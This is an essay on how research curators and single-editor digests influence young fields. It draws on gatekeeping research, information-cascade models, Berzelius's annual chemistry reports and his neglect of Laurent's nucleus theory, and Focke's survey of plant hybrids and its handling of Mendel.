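# How single-editor digests and literature curators shape a young research field

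## What a curator does and why a young field depends on one

A research curator chooses which existing work other people will see. Journal editors do this, as do people who write yearly reviews or post links to new papers on social media. One common form of curation is the single-editor digest, a regular publication in which one person selects, summarises and often judges other people's research. For example, the Swedish chemist Jöns Jacob Berzelius wrote annual reports on chemistry from 1821 to 1848, and the Alignment Newsletter covered AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, from 2018 to 2022. Curators save their readers a great deal of time. They have some influence over which ideas spread, though it is hard to say how much.

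The demand for curators comes from the volume of papers. In September 2026, researchers submitted 40,363 papers to arXiv, the main server for preprints (papers that authors release before peer review). Contaldi (2026) reports that this was the largest monthly total in arXiv's history. About 6,000 of the papers carried the artificial intelligence label. *Seeking, Reading, and Use of Scholarly Articles* (2019) describes a 2018 survey in which researchers reported reading an average of about 20 articles a month, or 239 a year, at roughly an hour each. The median was ten a month. Even at the average rate, a researcher would need about 25 years to read that month's artificial intelligence preprints.

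AI safety is a much smaller field, but it also produces more papers than its readers can keep up with. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to classify every paper accepted since 2019 at three leading machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS). It found 9 safety papers in 2019 and 999 in 2026, before the third conference of that year had taken place. The average reader would need about four years to read those 999. Survey papers, which summarise a topic for newcomers, used to help, but *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers* (2025) found 10,063 computer science surveys posted to arXiv between 2020 and 2024. Readers now need someone to tell them which surveys to read. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) argues that when a literature grows faster than a community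 can synthesise it, papers become harder to find and to relate to other work.

### The separate acts

A curator's work breaks down into several acts, and each can change what spreads in a different way:

- Finding. The curator has to come across a paper before anything else can happen. Someone who follows certain authors and forums will miss good work elsewhere without ever having decided against it.
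- Selecting. Most of what the curator finds still has to go, for lack of space or time or because it seems weak.
- Ordering. Something has to come first, and many readers stop partway down. The extra attention that an item gets because of its place in a list is an order effect.
- Summarising. Many readers never open the original, so for them the summary is the paper. If it contains a mistake, the mistake may reach more people than the paper does.
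- Judging. A line such as "worth reading in full" or "the main argument fails" affects who reads the paper and what they expect to find there.
- Archiving. Back issues and databases become the place where newcomers look years later. A paper that is missing there can easily go missing from the next literature review as well.

Someone who posts links mostly just finds and selects them. A journal editor selects and orders papers but leaves authors to explain their own work, while a digest editor may do all six. The distinction matters when we use evidence, because we can learn very little about the harm a bad summary can do from, for example, a study of list position.

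### Gatekeeping, from the kitchen to the newsroom

Writers usually call this kind of influence gatekeeping, which means deciding what passes through a channel that others depend on. The idea comes from wartime research on food. For *Forces Behind Food Habits and Methods of Change*, the social psychologist Kurt Lewin's staff interviewed 107 housewives in a Midwestern town in 1942. Lewin reasoned that families eat most of what reaches the table, so explaining what people eat requires explaining how food gets there. It arrives through channels such as shops, gardens and home canning, and a "gatekeeper" at the entrance to each channel lets it in or keeps it out. In these families the wife controlled every channel except, in some cases, the garden.

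Lewin later remarked that news travels through the same kind of channels. David Manning White took up this idea in *The "Gatekeeper"* (1950, reprinted 1964). He persuaded the wire editor of a Midwestern morning newspaper to keep every dispatch he rejected during one week in February 1949. After each night's work, the editor, whom White called Mr. Gates, wrote his reasons on the rejected copy. Three news agencies had sent him about 12,000 column inches, and he printed 1,297, or roughly a tenth.

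In his notes, Mr. Gates rejected one story because "he's too Red" and marked 18 others "B.S." He also admitted to White that he disliked Truman's economics and did little to help the Catholic Church. White concluded that the selection of news was "highly subjective", but the counts only partly support that conclusion. Of the reasons Mr. Gates wrote down, 423 were that a story was unworthy, while 910 concerned space, timing, distance or a better version from another agency. However, "no space" could also reflect a judgement of the story. When a cardinal complained about the agencies' coverage of a trial in Hungary, Mr. Gates rejected the story three times in one evening, and one of his notes read "No space—pure propaganda".

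A more serious objection is that Mr. Gates chose among very similar agency reports. Reese and Ballinger (2001) point this out in *The Roots of a Sociology of News* and add that later studies found he had largely reproduced the agencies' own mix of topics. His personal tastes show up less than one might expect. He told White that he went for human interest stories "in a big way", yet they made up 35% of the copy he received and 23% of the copy he used. Walter Gieber, who studied 16 wire editors in Wisconsin a few years later, found that they were passive and did little to examine incoming copy critically.

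Unlike Mr. Gates, who chose from stories that news agencies sent him, a research curator has to find the papers, which probably adds to their influence. But the curator's readers can also go straight to arXiv, whereas the newspaper's 30,000 subscribers could not read the wire themselves.

### Why a young field is more exposed

A curator's mistake has less effect in an old field, because textbooks already contain the main results, several journals compete, and enough specialists work on each topic that someone is likely to notice an omission. These safeguards are weaker in a young field.

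The first shortage is of readers. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, with another 500 on non-technical work. Some topics within such a field have almost no audience. The conference count found only 27 papers in eight years on agent foundations, the strand of AI safety that studies idealised agents mathematically. Conferences miss much of this work because it appears as preprints, reports and blog posts, which adds to the need for someone who knows where to look. Many authors are also new to the community. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had a link to an established safety organisation or funder; in 2026, 150 of the 954 whose text was available did. Newcomers presumably rely more on public guides than people who hear the news from colleagues. Small size can also help, because a few hundred people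 can keep up partly by talking to one another. A digest then matters less to insiders than to everyone else.

A young field may also have few alternatives to its curator. Reese and Ballinger quote the sociologist James Coleman, who remembered that only two people's judgements really mattered to students at Columbia University in the 1950s, and that sociology outside Columbia hardly existed for them. A student whose work puzzled both of those people had few other places to take it.

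Standards are also unsettled, so a reader has little to check a curator's verdict against. Machine learning as a whole gives some idea of the problem. In *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026) estimate that two reviewers' underlying readings of the same ICLR paper correlate at 0.19, down from 0.27 in 2023, where 1 would mean complete agreement. Differing standards are not the whole explanation, because through 2025 reviewers of a given paper disagreed about as much as before, while the papers bunched closer together in the middle. Either way, one expert's opinion of a paper is a weak guide to the next expert's.

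### How sensible people come to ignore their own evidence

Even when opinions are this noisy, the errors of many readers cancel out if the readers judge independently, but they may not if each reader sees what earlier readers chose. In an information cascade, people adopt a belief because others seem to hold it, so their agreement stops being evidence. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) showed in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* that this can happen among perfectly rational people who have no wish to conform.

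Suppose a new paper is equally likely to be good or bad. Researchers read it one after another, and each forms a private impression that is right 70% of the time. Each then either builds on the paper or ignores it. Later researchers see these choices but not the impressions behind them.

The first researcher follows their own impression. If the second has the same impression, they make the same choice. If their impression is the opposite, the evidence is evenly balanced and they toss a coin.

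Now suppose the first two researchers have both built on the paper, and the third privately thinks it is bad. The first researcher must have had a good impression, which cancels the third's bad one. The second researcher's choice is weaker evidence, since it may have come from a coin toss. After a first adoption, the second researcher adopts a good paper with probability 0.7 + 0.3/2 = 0.85, and a bad one with probability 0.3 + 0.7/2 = 0.65. The odds that the paper is good are 85 to 65, a probability of about 57%, so the third researcher should build on it despite their own reading. They would also have built on it if they had thought it was good, so the fourth researcher learns nothing from their choice. The fourth is therefore in the same position as the third, and so is everyone after that.

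The cascade can also lead researchers to ignore a good paper. When the paper is good, the first two researchers both adopt it 59.5% of the time and both ignore it 19.5% of the time. In the remaining 21% of cases they split, and the process starts again with the third. The chance that everyone ends up ignoring a good paper is therefore 0.195/(0.595 + 0.195), or about 25%. If eleven researchers instead compared their private impressions and took a majority vote, they would be wrong 8% of the time.

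Bikhchandani and colleagues show that if the first person to choose is even slightly better informed than the others, everyone else immediately copies that choice. If a curator who is right 72% of the time goes first, the whole field is right 72% of the time, which is worse than the 75% it would have reached without an expert going first. A curator who is right 90% of the time is well worth following. Such cascades arise because people see choices without the evidence behind them, so a bare list of recommended papers is more likely to start one than a summary that sets out the evidence and lets readers combine it with their own. Cascades are also fragile. They depend on the impressions of only a few early people, so a small amount of new public evidence can break one.

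Real people rely on their own signals more than the model assumes. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 13 experiments and found that the average participant went against their own signal only when the odds of its being wrong were above 2 to 1. The third researcher above faces odds of only 1.3 to 1, and would probably have stuck with their own view. But participants in such experiments have a private signal, while researchers in a field with far too much to read usually have not opened the paper and so have none.

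### Rejecting an idea and failing to understand it

Lewin noticed that some foods never reach the gate because people don't think of them as food, as with Americans and live grasshoppers. Similarly, every researcher works within a framework, a set of assumptions about which questions and results matter, and may not recognize work from a different framework as a contribution at all.

A curator who understands an idea and rejects it can publish a criticism, which the authors can answer and readers can judge. If the curator doesn't understand the idea, the result is either silence or a faulty summary. Silence is hard to answer because the idea may have been left out only for lack of space. A faulty summary may be worse, because readers think they know the position and have no reason to look further. Curators themselves may not be able to tell whether they have understood an idea they reject.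 Mr. Gates rejected 26 stories as "too vague", and in White's table this counts as a fault in the stories. Some of them no doubt were vague, but an argument can also seem vague to a reader who doesn't know its premises.

Something similar happened to White's own study. Reese and Ballinger describe how Wilbur Schramm and Donald Roberts treated it in a widely read collection that helped to define the young field of communication research. Most of the field then studied the effects of media on audiences, whereas White had asked who makes the news and how. The collection cited his study as evidence about effects, on the grounds that what an editor rejects cannot influence anyone. The field largely left White's question alone, though nobody had refuted it, until sociologists from outside took it up in the 1970s. One of them, Gaye Tuchman, said that she could not have written her book on newsmaking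 if she had read much media research.

A reasonable test of a curator is whether they can restate a position and the reasons for it in a way that those who hold it accept. The test is imperfect because people sometimes object to a fair summary that makes their view look weak, and members of one school often disagree about what the school believes. But it does at least separate curators who can explain why people hold a view before saying where it goes wrong from those who can't.

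### Why later citations prove little

Papers in a digest may collect far more citations than other papers even if the digest has no influence, because good curators pick good papers, which would have done well anyway. This selection effect can be large. Suppose half the papers in a field are good and collect 20 citations each, while the rest collect 5. If a curator who can tell them apart 70% of the time publishes a digest that nobody reads, the chosen papers will average 15.5 citations, 63% more than the 9.5 the others average.

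One remedy is to compare each chosen paper with a matched control, which is a paper the curator did not choose but that has a similar date, topic and author citation record. This removes the part of the gap that comes from those traits, but not the part that comes from what the curator noticed by reading the paper. Matching on review scores would only partly solve this. If two readings correlate at 0.19, papers with the same score from one reviewer still have about four-fifths of the original variance in quality, and averaging three reviews leaves about three-fifths. Here "quality" means whatever reviewers agree on, since, as Arbuzov and colleagues note, nobody observes true quality. However, a curator who judges as erratically as a typical reviewer is choosing partly at random, which leaves less of a selection effect to correct.

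Timing causes a separate problem, because curators often notice papers that are already attracting attention. Contaldi describes a similar problem in research on whether language models make scientists more productive. One study dated each scientist's adoption of the models from the first month in which a detector flagged one of their abstracts. A flag is more likely in a month when a scientist posts many papers, and critics found that the method showed a gain even with placebo adoption dates. The same check works for curators if researchers give a set of papers false recommendation dates and see whether an "effect" appears.

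Randomisation deals with selection far better. If chance decides which papers appear in a digest, or in what order, the papers that get more exposure will be as good on average as the rest, even in ways that no one can measure. Any later difference beyond ordinary chance then comes from the exposure. That difference may still overstate what the field gained, because readers may have spent time on the promoted papers that they would otherwise have spent on the others. The result also applies only to the decision that was randomised, and few editors will let chance choose their papers, because readers want the editor's selection. Randomising among the papers on a curator's list also cannot measure what the field loses when the curator fails to recognise a paper as a candidate.

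## Berzelius's annual reports on chemistry, 1821 to 1848

From 1821 until shortly before his death in 1848, Berzelius reviewed the new literature in all of chemistry every year and published his opinion of it. His reports are an unusually long record of this kind, and now that people know which ideas mattered, it is easier to see what the field lost by overlooking one. About halfway through the series, organic chemists began to reject the theory on which he had built his own work.

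### Two months every spring

Berzelius was already famous when he began his annual reports. He had measured the atomic weights of most of the known elements and introduced the letter symbols that chemists still use. He became secretary of the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences in 1818, and after a reorganisation in 1820 the Academy's officers started to present yearly accounts of progress in their subjects. Berzelius tried to cover work from all of Europe, while his colleagues wrote shorter and milder surveys that gave more attention to Swedish work.

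The historian Alan Rocke writes in *Berzelius, Jöns Jacob* that Berzelius spent two months of every spring on a critical summary of the previous year's papers and books, which he had to finish by the Academy's annual meeting on 31 March. *Jacob Berzelius åsikter och betydelse för dagens naturvetenskapliga forskning*, an essay from the Swedish Chemical Society, describes the report as both a readable account for the public and a professional review, usually several hundred pages long. Berzelius also used it to give his own views and to add to other people's published work. There were 27 volumes by the time he died.

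Few foreign chemists read Swedish. Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac, one of the leading chemists in Paris, wrote to Berzelius in 1826 that he wanted one of his children to learn it but could not find a suitable dictionary or grammar. Most readers therefore depended on the German edition. Friedrich Wöhler, a former pupil who had mastered Swedish, translated most of it for little money. Translation took time. The title page of Berzelius's *Jahres-Bericht über die Fortschritte der physischen Wissenschaften* shows that a report he submitted in March 1829 came out in Tübingen in 1830, so a German reader who relied on it might hear of a paper from early 1828 two years late.

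According to Rocke, chemists waited anxiously for each volume, partly for the summaries and partly for the sharp verdicts. In the 1827 report, for example, Berzelius explained an oddity in a paper by the French chemist Jean-Baptiste Dumas by saying that Dumas did not read German. Rocke judges that a favourable notice from Berzelius could make a scientific career and that severe criticism could badly damage one.

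That may well be right, but the reports were only one source of his power. Berzelius wrote the standard textbook and corresponded with almost every active chemist. Abbri (2019), in *Discovering Elements in a Scandinavian Context*, names half a dozen young Germans who went to work in his Stockholm laboratory, several of whom later became professors in Germany. His praise also tended to go to people who would probably have done well without it. After meeting Hermann Kolbe in Göttingen, he wrote warmly about Kolbe's first research project, and Kolbe kept a letter from him as a talisman for the rest of his life. But Kolbe was a talented student of Wöhler's, so it is hard to say how much difference the praise made.

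### What one reader could put together

Because Berzelius read everything, he could also notice when puzzling results from different laboratories were examples of the same phenomenon, and he named several of these phenomena. Henry Leicester, who wrote an older entry on Berzelius for the same reference work as Rocke, traces some of Berzelius's most lasting general ideas to compiling the reports.

Chemists had assumed that two substances with the same elements in the same proportions must be the same substance. Then Wöhler analysed the cyanates, Justus Liebig analysed the fulminates, which are explosive, and their results were identical. Taken alone, this looked like a mistake by one of the chemists. Berzelius collected other such cases and in 1831 proposed the word isomerism for the phenomenon. In 1840 he suggested allotropy for the similar case in which one element exists in different forms.

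Berzelius took longer to develop the idea of catalysis. Johann Döbereiner had found that platinum makes gases combine at ordinary temperatures, sometimes with enough heat to start a fire. Berzelius listed this among the great discoveries of recent years in his report of March 1825, where he also mentioned that other solids have the same property to some degree. Over the next decade he gathered many more reactions that happen only when a third substance is present, which seems to come out unchanged. In 1835 he attributed them to a "catalytic force" and admitted that he did not know what it was.

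Someone else would probably have made these connections before long. Eilhard Mitscherlich, another former pupil, had already grouped some of the same reactions together as decomposition by "contact". Still, Berzelius made a real contribution, which a reader of a single specialty could not easily have made. He could recognise that the reactions belonged together without being able to explain any of them.

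### Every compound has two halves

Berzelius's theory of what holds compounds together came from his early experiments. In 1803 he and his friend Wilhelm Hisinger reported that an electric current splits salts in solution, with acids and oxygen collecting at the positive pole and alkalis at the negative one. He concluded that electrical attraction had held the parts together, and he ranked the elements by their electrical character, from oxygen (the most negative) to potassium (the most positive).

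Compounds then build up in pairs. Potassium joins oxygen to form potassium oxide, but the charges don't quite cancel, so the oxide stays slightly positive. Sulphur and oxygen form a compound that stays slightly negative. These two compounds attract each other and form potassium sulphate. If some charge is left over, potassium sulphate can join aluminium sulphate to make alum, and alum can take up water. At every stage there are exactly two parts, one positive and one negative. Berzelius insisted in 1819 that this must hold for every compound, however many elements it contains, "since there is no third force".

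Physicists mostly ignored this dualistic theory. Leicester notes that Berzelius confused the quantity of electricity with its intensity. But the theory helped chemists make sense of a huge number of minerals and salts, and Merz (1906), in a history of European thought, describes it as almost completely dominant for twenty years from 1818.

Organic chemistry was a much younger subject. In 1836 Liebig listed only 331 organic substances whose analyses he trusted. Röker (2012), in *Die Suche nach der Struktur organischer Verbindungen*, quotes an 1835 letter in which Wöhler compared the field to a tropical jungle, a monstrous thicket with no way out.

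In 1832 Liebig and Wöhler found what looked like the first way to make sense of organic compounds. They showed that a group of carbon, hydrogen and oxygen atoms, which they called benzoyl, passes intact through a series of reactions. Such a group, or radical, seemed to play the part in organic compounds that an element plays in mineral ones. Berzelius was so pleased that he suggested naming the radical after the dawn. However, his theory required oxygen to combine with a radical, not form part of one, so by 1833 his annual report described benzoyl as a compound of two oxygen atoms with a simpler radical, C₁₄H₁₀.

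This is an early case of Berzelius redescribing other people's results to fit his own theory. But in the same year he also gave readers a way to separate the results from his interpretation. He recommended writing two formulas for an organic substance, one of which, the empirical formula, gives only the result of the analysis.

### Chlorine in the place of hydrogen

In 1834 Dumas reported that chlorine can replace hydrogen in some organic compounds. This was already awkward for Berzelius, who ranked hydrogen as electrically positive and chlorine as strongly negative. If chlorine replaces a positive atom, the negative part of the compound should repel it, and the compound should fall apart or become something very different.

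In the late 1830s Dumas exposed acetic acid, the acid in vinegar, to chlorine in sunlight. Chlorine replaced three of the four hydrogen atoms, but the resulting acid still behaved much like acetic acid. Merz calls the idea of substitution the "death-blow" to Berzelius's theory. Leicester thinks Berzelius saw this perfectly well and could not accept that negative chlorine had replaced positive hydrogen, because his whole theory would have collapsed.

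Dumas's former assistant Auguste Laurent had gone further in 1836. He proposed that every organic compound contains a nucleus of carbon and hydrogen, and that other atoms can either replace hydrogen inside the nucleus, which changes the compound little, or attach to the outside, where they are much more reactive. His evidence included an oily liquid that forms when ethene reacts with chlorine. Potash, a strong alkali, removes half of the liquid's chlorine. Laurent inferred that this half sat outside the nucleus and that the other half had replaced hydrogen within it.

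He explained acids in the same way, proposing that oxygen on the outside of a nucleus makes a substance acidic and oxygen inside does not. Röker regards this as the first time anyone had treated an atom's position in a molecule as deciding how it behaves. The idea also suggested an answer to a question Berzelius himself had made prominent, which was why isomers differ even though they contain the same atoms in the same proportions. The arrangement of the atoms could explain the difference.

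The theory had serious weaknesses. The nuclei were speculative, and Laurent did not describe their geometry until 1840, when he proposed a prism with carbon atoms at its corners and hydrogen atoms between them during a priority dispute with Dumas. Other chemists questioned his skill as an experimenter, and even his friend and ally Charles Gerhardt pointed out errors in his account. Dumas also rejected Laurent's ideas at first, although according to Merz, his own experiments later led him to something similar. In an 1840 paper in Liebig's journal, Dumas asked whether substitution forces chemists to drastically revise the importance they had given to radicals.

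### How the reports handled it

Berzelius used his annual reports to attack the substitution theory with growing violence. But according to Röker, he considered it unnecessary to report Laurent's nucleus theory at all. Röker takes this from Ernst von Meyer's 1905 history of chemistry, so the evidence is second-hand, but it fits the tone of Berzelius's correspondence with Liebig, where Laurent's work is called "fog chemistry".

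The first report, in 1821, helps to explain why he might have thought this proper. In its introduction, Berzelius distinguished two kinds of science, one that moves from observation towards laws and another that moves from a general principle down to the facts. He compared the second kind to the flight of Icarus, and wrote that the public should receive only its results and never the speculation. He added that the Academy would consider only experience and theories that grew out of it. He was thinking mainly of the German philosophers of nature, whom he despised. But what counted as speculation depended on who applied the rule. Berzelius's own theory also went far beyond the experiments with salts on which he had based it, and after thirty years it probably no longer felt to him like speculation.

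Liebig had similar objections to Laurent, but he put them in print. In October 1837 he told Berzelius that he had just published a long criticism of Laurent's theory. He wrote that an opinion without established facts behind it was a curse for science, and that unless they killed this one, they would lose the right to shut the door on others that were just as unfounded. Even so, the criticism ran to 31 pages in Liebig's journal, where a German chemist could read what Laurent believed and what was supposedly wrong with it. Anyone who relied on Berzelius's annual report would not have had that chance.

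Wöhler, who was still translating the reports, joined in with a satire in the same journal in 1840. Writing as S. C. H. Windler (*Schwindler* is German for swindler), he announced a compound in which chlorine had replaced every atom without changing its properties. He exaggerated, since Dumas had claimed nothing of the sort for most compounds, but the satire shows what seemed absurd to people who had learned chemistry from Berzelius.

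### The copulae

Berzelius's answer was more ingenious than the attacks suggest. He proposed that some compounds consist of an active part and a passive part, or copula, which does not affect the active part's chemical character and stays attached when the active part combines with something else.

Chemists at the time usually wrote an acid's formula without its water. In modern atomic weights, acetic acid then becomes C₄H₆O₃, which stands for two molecules with one molecule of water removed. Dumas's chlorinated acid becomes C₄Cl₆O₃. Berzelius split the second formula like this:

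C₄Cl₆O₃ = C₂Cl₆ + C₂O₃

The C₂O₃ is oxalic acid without its water, and the C₂Cl₆ is a known chloride of carbon, here acting as the copula. Berzelius still described ordinary acetic acid as a radical, C₄H₆, combined with three oxygen atoms. If the two acids have such different structures, chlorine has not simply taken hydrogen's place, and the contradiction disappears.

In 1842 the Belgian chemist Louis Melsens, working with Dumas, reversed the reaction. He treated the chlorinated acid with potassium dissolved in mercury, in the presence of water, and got ordinary acetic acid. Chemists could now turn either acid into the other by swapping chlorine and hydrogen, which made it very hard to maintain that the two had unrelated structures.

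Berzelius gave way on this point and wrote acetic acid in the same form as its chlorinated relative:

C₄H₆O₃ = C₂H₆ + C₂O₃

The copula was now a group of carbon and hydrogen atoms, and Berzelius had to admit that chlorine could replace its hydrogen without much effect on the acid. He could still say that electrical attraction held the rest of the molecule together. But he had kept the theory by no longer applying it to the part of the molecule where it failed, so chemists could no longer use it to predict how that part would behave.

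### The book that Liebig dedicated to him

Liebig had meanwhile moved on to the chemistry of animals, and he dedicated his 1842 book on it to Berzelius. Berzelius criticised the book severely in his annual report of March 1843. In a note to the review, which Kemisamfundet reprints, he thanked his "highly honoured friend" for the dedication and said he had loved animal physiology since his student days. But he objected that Liebig tried to persuade readers that probabilities were established truths. A few might prove true as knowledge grew, he wrote, but most would not. He added that two friends should be able to disagree about such things, and that private considerations must never come before the interests of science.

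The friendship did not last, but the criticism was fair. One of the book's main claims was that muscles get their energy by breaking down protein. In 1865 two scientists tested this by climbing a Swiss mountain on a protein-free diet and measuring the nitrogen in their urine. They had broken down far too little protein to account for the climb. Although politeness would have been easier, Berzelius had held a powerful friend's book to the same standard he used against Laurent, and had found a real fault in it.

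### Was the opposition reasonable?

The historian John Brooke, who studied the letters that Laurent and Berzelius exchanged about substitution, disputes the usual account of Berzelius as a great chemist who grew old and stubborn. Rocke finds Brooke's case persuasive and summarizes it as the view that Berzelius's opposition, seen sympathetically and in context, was neither unreasonable nor unproductive.

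Much supports the claim that it was reasonable for Berzelius to hold on to dualism. His theory explained why atoms combine, by electrical attraction between opposite charges, whereas his opponents could not say what held their molecules together. Leicester points out that even the later structural chemists drew bonds as lines or brackets without trying to explain what the lines represented. A chemist who gave up dualism in 1840 would have lost an explanation that worked for thousands of minerals without gaining one for organic compounds. When physicists explained chemical bonds in the twentieth century, electrical attraction turned out to explain salts well.

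The best evidence that Berzelius's copula idea was productive comes from Kolbe, who took it up with enthusiasm as a student in Göttingen and used it to plan experiments. By 1845 he had made the chlorinated acid from carbon disulphide, which chemists can make from its elements, and had thereby found a route to acetic acid. A few years later he passed a current through a solution of an acetic acid salt and obtained carbon dioxide and a gas that he took to be the free copula. The gas was actually ethane, which forms when two of the groups join, but he was right that acetic acid contains the group. Modern chemists write acetic acid as CH₃–COOH, divided where Berzelius divided it after 1842.

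But Kolbe had to change the idea before he could use it. Merz reports that Kolbe gave up Berzelius's belief in unalterable radicals because he had to account for the facts of substitution. The productive version therefore accepted what Dumas and Laurent had found, which Berzelius himself did only in response to Melsens's experiment.

Defending a theory is also different from editing a report. A science can benefit when someone able defends an embattled theory for as long as possible, because the defence may produce something useful, as this one did. But that defence doesn't require leaving the rival theory out of the annual survey. Brooke's argument, at least as Rocke summarises it, clears Berzelius as a theorist but is a much weaker defence of him as the editor others relied on to learn what Laurent had proposed.

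### Did the reports hold chemistry back?

One of the shorter entries printed with Rocke's and Leicester's repeats a saying that a new idea might as well be forgotten once Berzelius had condemned it. But Leicester writes that by the time Berzelius died, his younger colleagues generally disregarded his opinions. The two statements may describe different decades. Rocke dates the height of Berzelius's authority in Germany to the 1820s and 1830s, and Laurent published his theory in 1836, when that authority was still considerable.

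If the reports did slow the acceptance of Laurent's theory, the effect should have been greatest in Germany, where the most people read them. There is some evidence of this. Leopold Gmelin, the Heidelberg chemist who edited the main German handbook of chemistry, complained in 1848 that the theory had not received the attention it deserved, "especially in Germany". But German chemists had also read Liebig's criticism and Wöhler's satire, and many thought French chemistry too speculative. Few chemists in France recognised Laurent's importance quickly either, though they relied less on Berzelius's reports to hear about him. Laurent's career suffered, and he ended up as an assayer at the Paris mint, but his long quarrel with Dumas is at least as likely a cause as anything Berzelius wrote or left out.

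Gmelin's handbook comes close to testing the opposite case, in which a compiler takes up a neglected theory. Wöhler reported in 1841 that Gmelin had been in despair over how to arrange the organic volume. Gmelin eventually compared Berzelius's approach with Laurent's on selected examples and, to the surprise of German chemists, arranged the volume by Laurent's nuclei. He felt all the more obliged to explain the theory because it had received so little notice. Berzelius saw the first part in 1846 and admired Gmelin's talent for collecting everything good and bad in concentrated form. But he told Wöhler that the book would be even more valuable if Gmelin did not try to guide readers with his own views, although Berzelius did the same in his annual reports.

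Gmelin's handbook remained the most important reference work in organic chemistry until Friedrich Beilstein's replaced it in the 1880s. The nucleus theory became visible again, but Röker finds that it never won general acceptance. In 1854 Kolbe called it a fantasy painting that tasted too much of the philosophy of nature, an objection that could have come from Berzelius's first report. Chemists were more willing to use Laurent's way of classifying compounds, which Beilstein later built on. Prominent support in the leading handbook did not establish the theory, so silence in the annual report was probably not what had held it back.

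Berzelius also failed to persuade other chemists when he was right. Rocke notes that Berzelius's 1826 atomic weights needed only minor changes to become the basis of modern chemistry, but that most European chemists took another generation to agree on one system. In 1848, Gmelin's handbook still listed carbon as 6 and oxygen as 8, half the modern values. This disagreement probably delayed the theory of molecular structure more than any review did, because chemists who assign different formulas to the same substance can hardly compare ideas about how its atoms are arranged. The modern weights prevailed only after an international congress at Karlsruhe in 1860. August Kekulé had proposed in 1858, 22 years after Laurent's paper, that carbon atoms link in chains.

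The evidence supports at most a local and temporary effect. Some German readers in the late 1830s and 1840s probably took Laurent less seriously, or heard of him later, than they would have with a fairer annual report. Chemists working on substitution themselves did not need Berzelius's reports to learn about it.

### Several writers in place of one

The Swedish report continued for a while after Berzelius's death. Svanberg submitted the thirtieth volume of *Jahres-Bericht über die Fortschritte der Chemie* to the Academy in March 1850, and its title page describes it as a continuation. By then, Liebig and the chemist and historian Hermann Kopp had started a competing annual report in Giessen, beginning with the literature of 1847 and 1848. They divided the work among several colleagues, including the physicist Heinrich Buff and the chemist Heinrich Will, and covered physics, mineralogy and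 geology as well as chemistry.

With this arrangement, one contributor's dislike of a theory could spoil only part of the report. But a single person was less likely to read the whole literature and notice, as Berzelius had with catalysis, that scattered results belonged together. The new editors were not neutral newcomers either. Liebig had been one of Laurent's fiercest scientific opponents, and Kopp wrote in 1873 that it was painful to recall how those opponents had treated Laurent.

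## Focke's 1881 survey of plant hybrids and the neglect of Mendel

Wilhelm Olbers Focke, a physician and botanist in Bremen, cited Gregor Mendel fifteen times in *Die Pflanzen-Mischlinge* (1881), a survey of everything he could find about plant hybrids, but readers could not have learned from it what Mendel had discovered. Unlike Berzelius, who left a theory he disliked out of his annual reports, Focke had no quarrel with Mendel. Several of the botanists who made Mendel famous in 1900 probably still found his work through Focke's survey.

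### What Mendel found in peas

Mendel was a friar and science teacher in Brünn, now Brno, who spent eight years crossing varieties of garden pea and published his results in 1866. In one experiment he crossed round-seeded peas with wrinkled-seeded ones, and all the hybrid seeds were round. From these he grew 253 plants, which he left to self-fertilise. Of the 7,324 seeds they produced, 5,474 were round and 1,850 wrinkled, a ratio of 2.96 to 1.

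In modern terms, each hybrid has one factor for round seeds and one for wrinkled, and each egg or pollen cell is equally likely to get either. A new seed can therefore get the round factor from both the egg and the pollen, from the egg only, from the pollen only, or from neither, and these four cases are equally likely. One round factor is enough to make a seed round (Mendel called such a trait dominant), so three of the four cases produce round seeds, which gives a ratio of 3 to 1. An exact 3 to 1 split would have been 5,493 round seeds. Mendel was 19 short, and chance alone typically shifts such a count by about 37.

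The theory also predicts that a third of the round seeds will breed true and the rest will again produce both round and wrinkled seeds. Seven traits, each controlled by one pair of factors, give 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations, of which 2⁷ = 128 breed true. The statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher (1936) judged in *Has Mendel's Work Been Rediscovered?* that Mendel understood these consequences considerably better than the first geneticists who took up his work.

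Mendel's paper appeared in the proceedings of Brünn's natural science society, and historians disagree about how widely the proceedings circulated. *The Mendelian and Non-Mendelian Origins of Genetics* (Gliboff, 2015) counts over 300 subscribers, besides honorary members and exchanges with other institutions. *The extent of Charles Darwin's knowledge of Mendel* (Sclater, 2006) concludes from the society's circulation list that few people saw them. Mendel also had forty offprints, but historians know what happened to only a few (Fairbanks, 2019, *Mendel and Darwin*).

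In 1867 a weekly paper in Bamberg, then a centre of vegetable growing, also published a shortened version of Mendel's paper. *Ein verkanntes Genie?* (Mielewczik, Vollmann, Moll-Mielewczik and colleagues, 2023) reports that this version left out all the mathematics. Botanists could therefore get Mendel's paper, but they needed a reason to look for it.

### A catalogue arranged by plant

Focke tried to give botanists reasons of that kind. He wrote in his introduction that people had been breeding and describing hybrids for 120 years, but nobody had seriously tried to bring the scattered observations together. Many facts had been lost, he added, and strange prejudices had passed from handbook to handbook. He had started collecting the observations for his own instruction. He had made some crosses himself, but regretted that he had never been able to do so on a large scale.

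Focke thought the main value of his book was its catalogue of known facts, and he avoided theory except where the facts led him to it. The catalogue fills about 425 of some 530 pages and goes through the plant kingdom family by family. Under clematis, for example, he reports that the nursery Jackman and Son in Woking crossed a species with dull purple flowers and one with pale blue flowers, and got a rich violet flower. Under meadow rue, he discusses whether several rare plants are hybrids.

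These entries show which questions Focke thought researchers were asking: which plants will cross, who has crossed them, whether the hybrids are fertile and what they look like. These are sensible questions for a gardener who wants a new flower or a botanist who has to name a strange plant. Later chapters rearrange the material by theme, but only about five pages cover the offspring of hybrids, which was Mendel's subject.

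Mendel's work fitted badly into this scheme. He had chosen peas as a simple case from which to work out how hybrids behave in general, but Focke's catalogue was arranged by family. Peas and beans had separate entries among the legumes, and hawkweeds, which Mendel also crossed, came about a hundred pages later with the daisies. Focke cited him under the plants Mendel had crossed. Sclater points out that Focke described the bean and hawkweed experiments in more detail than the pea experiments, although Mendel's theory rests on the peas.

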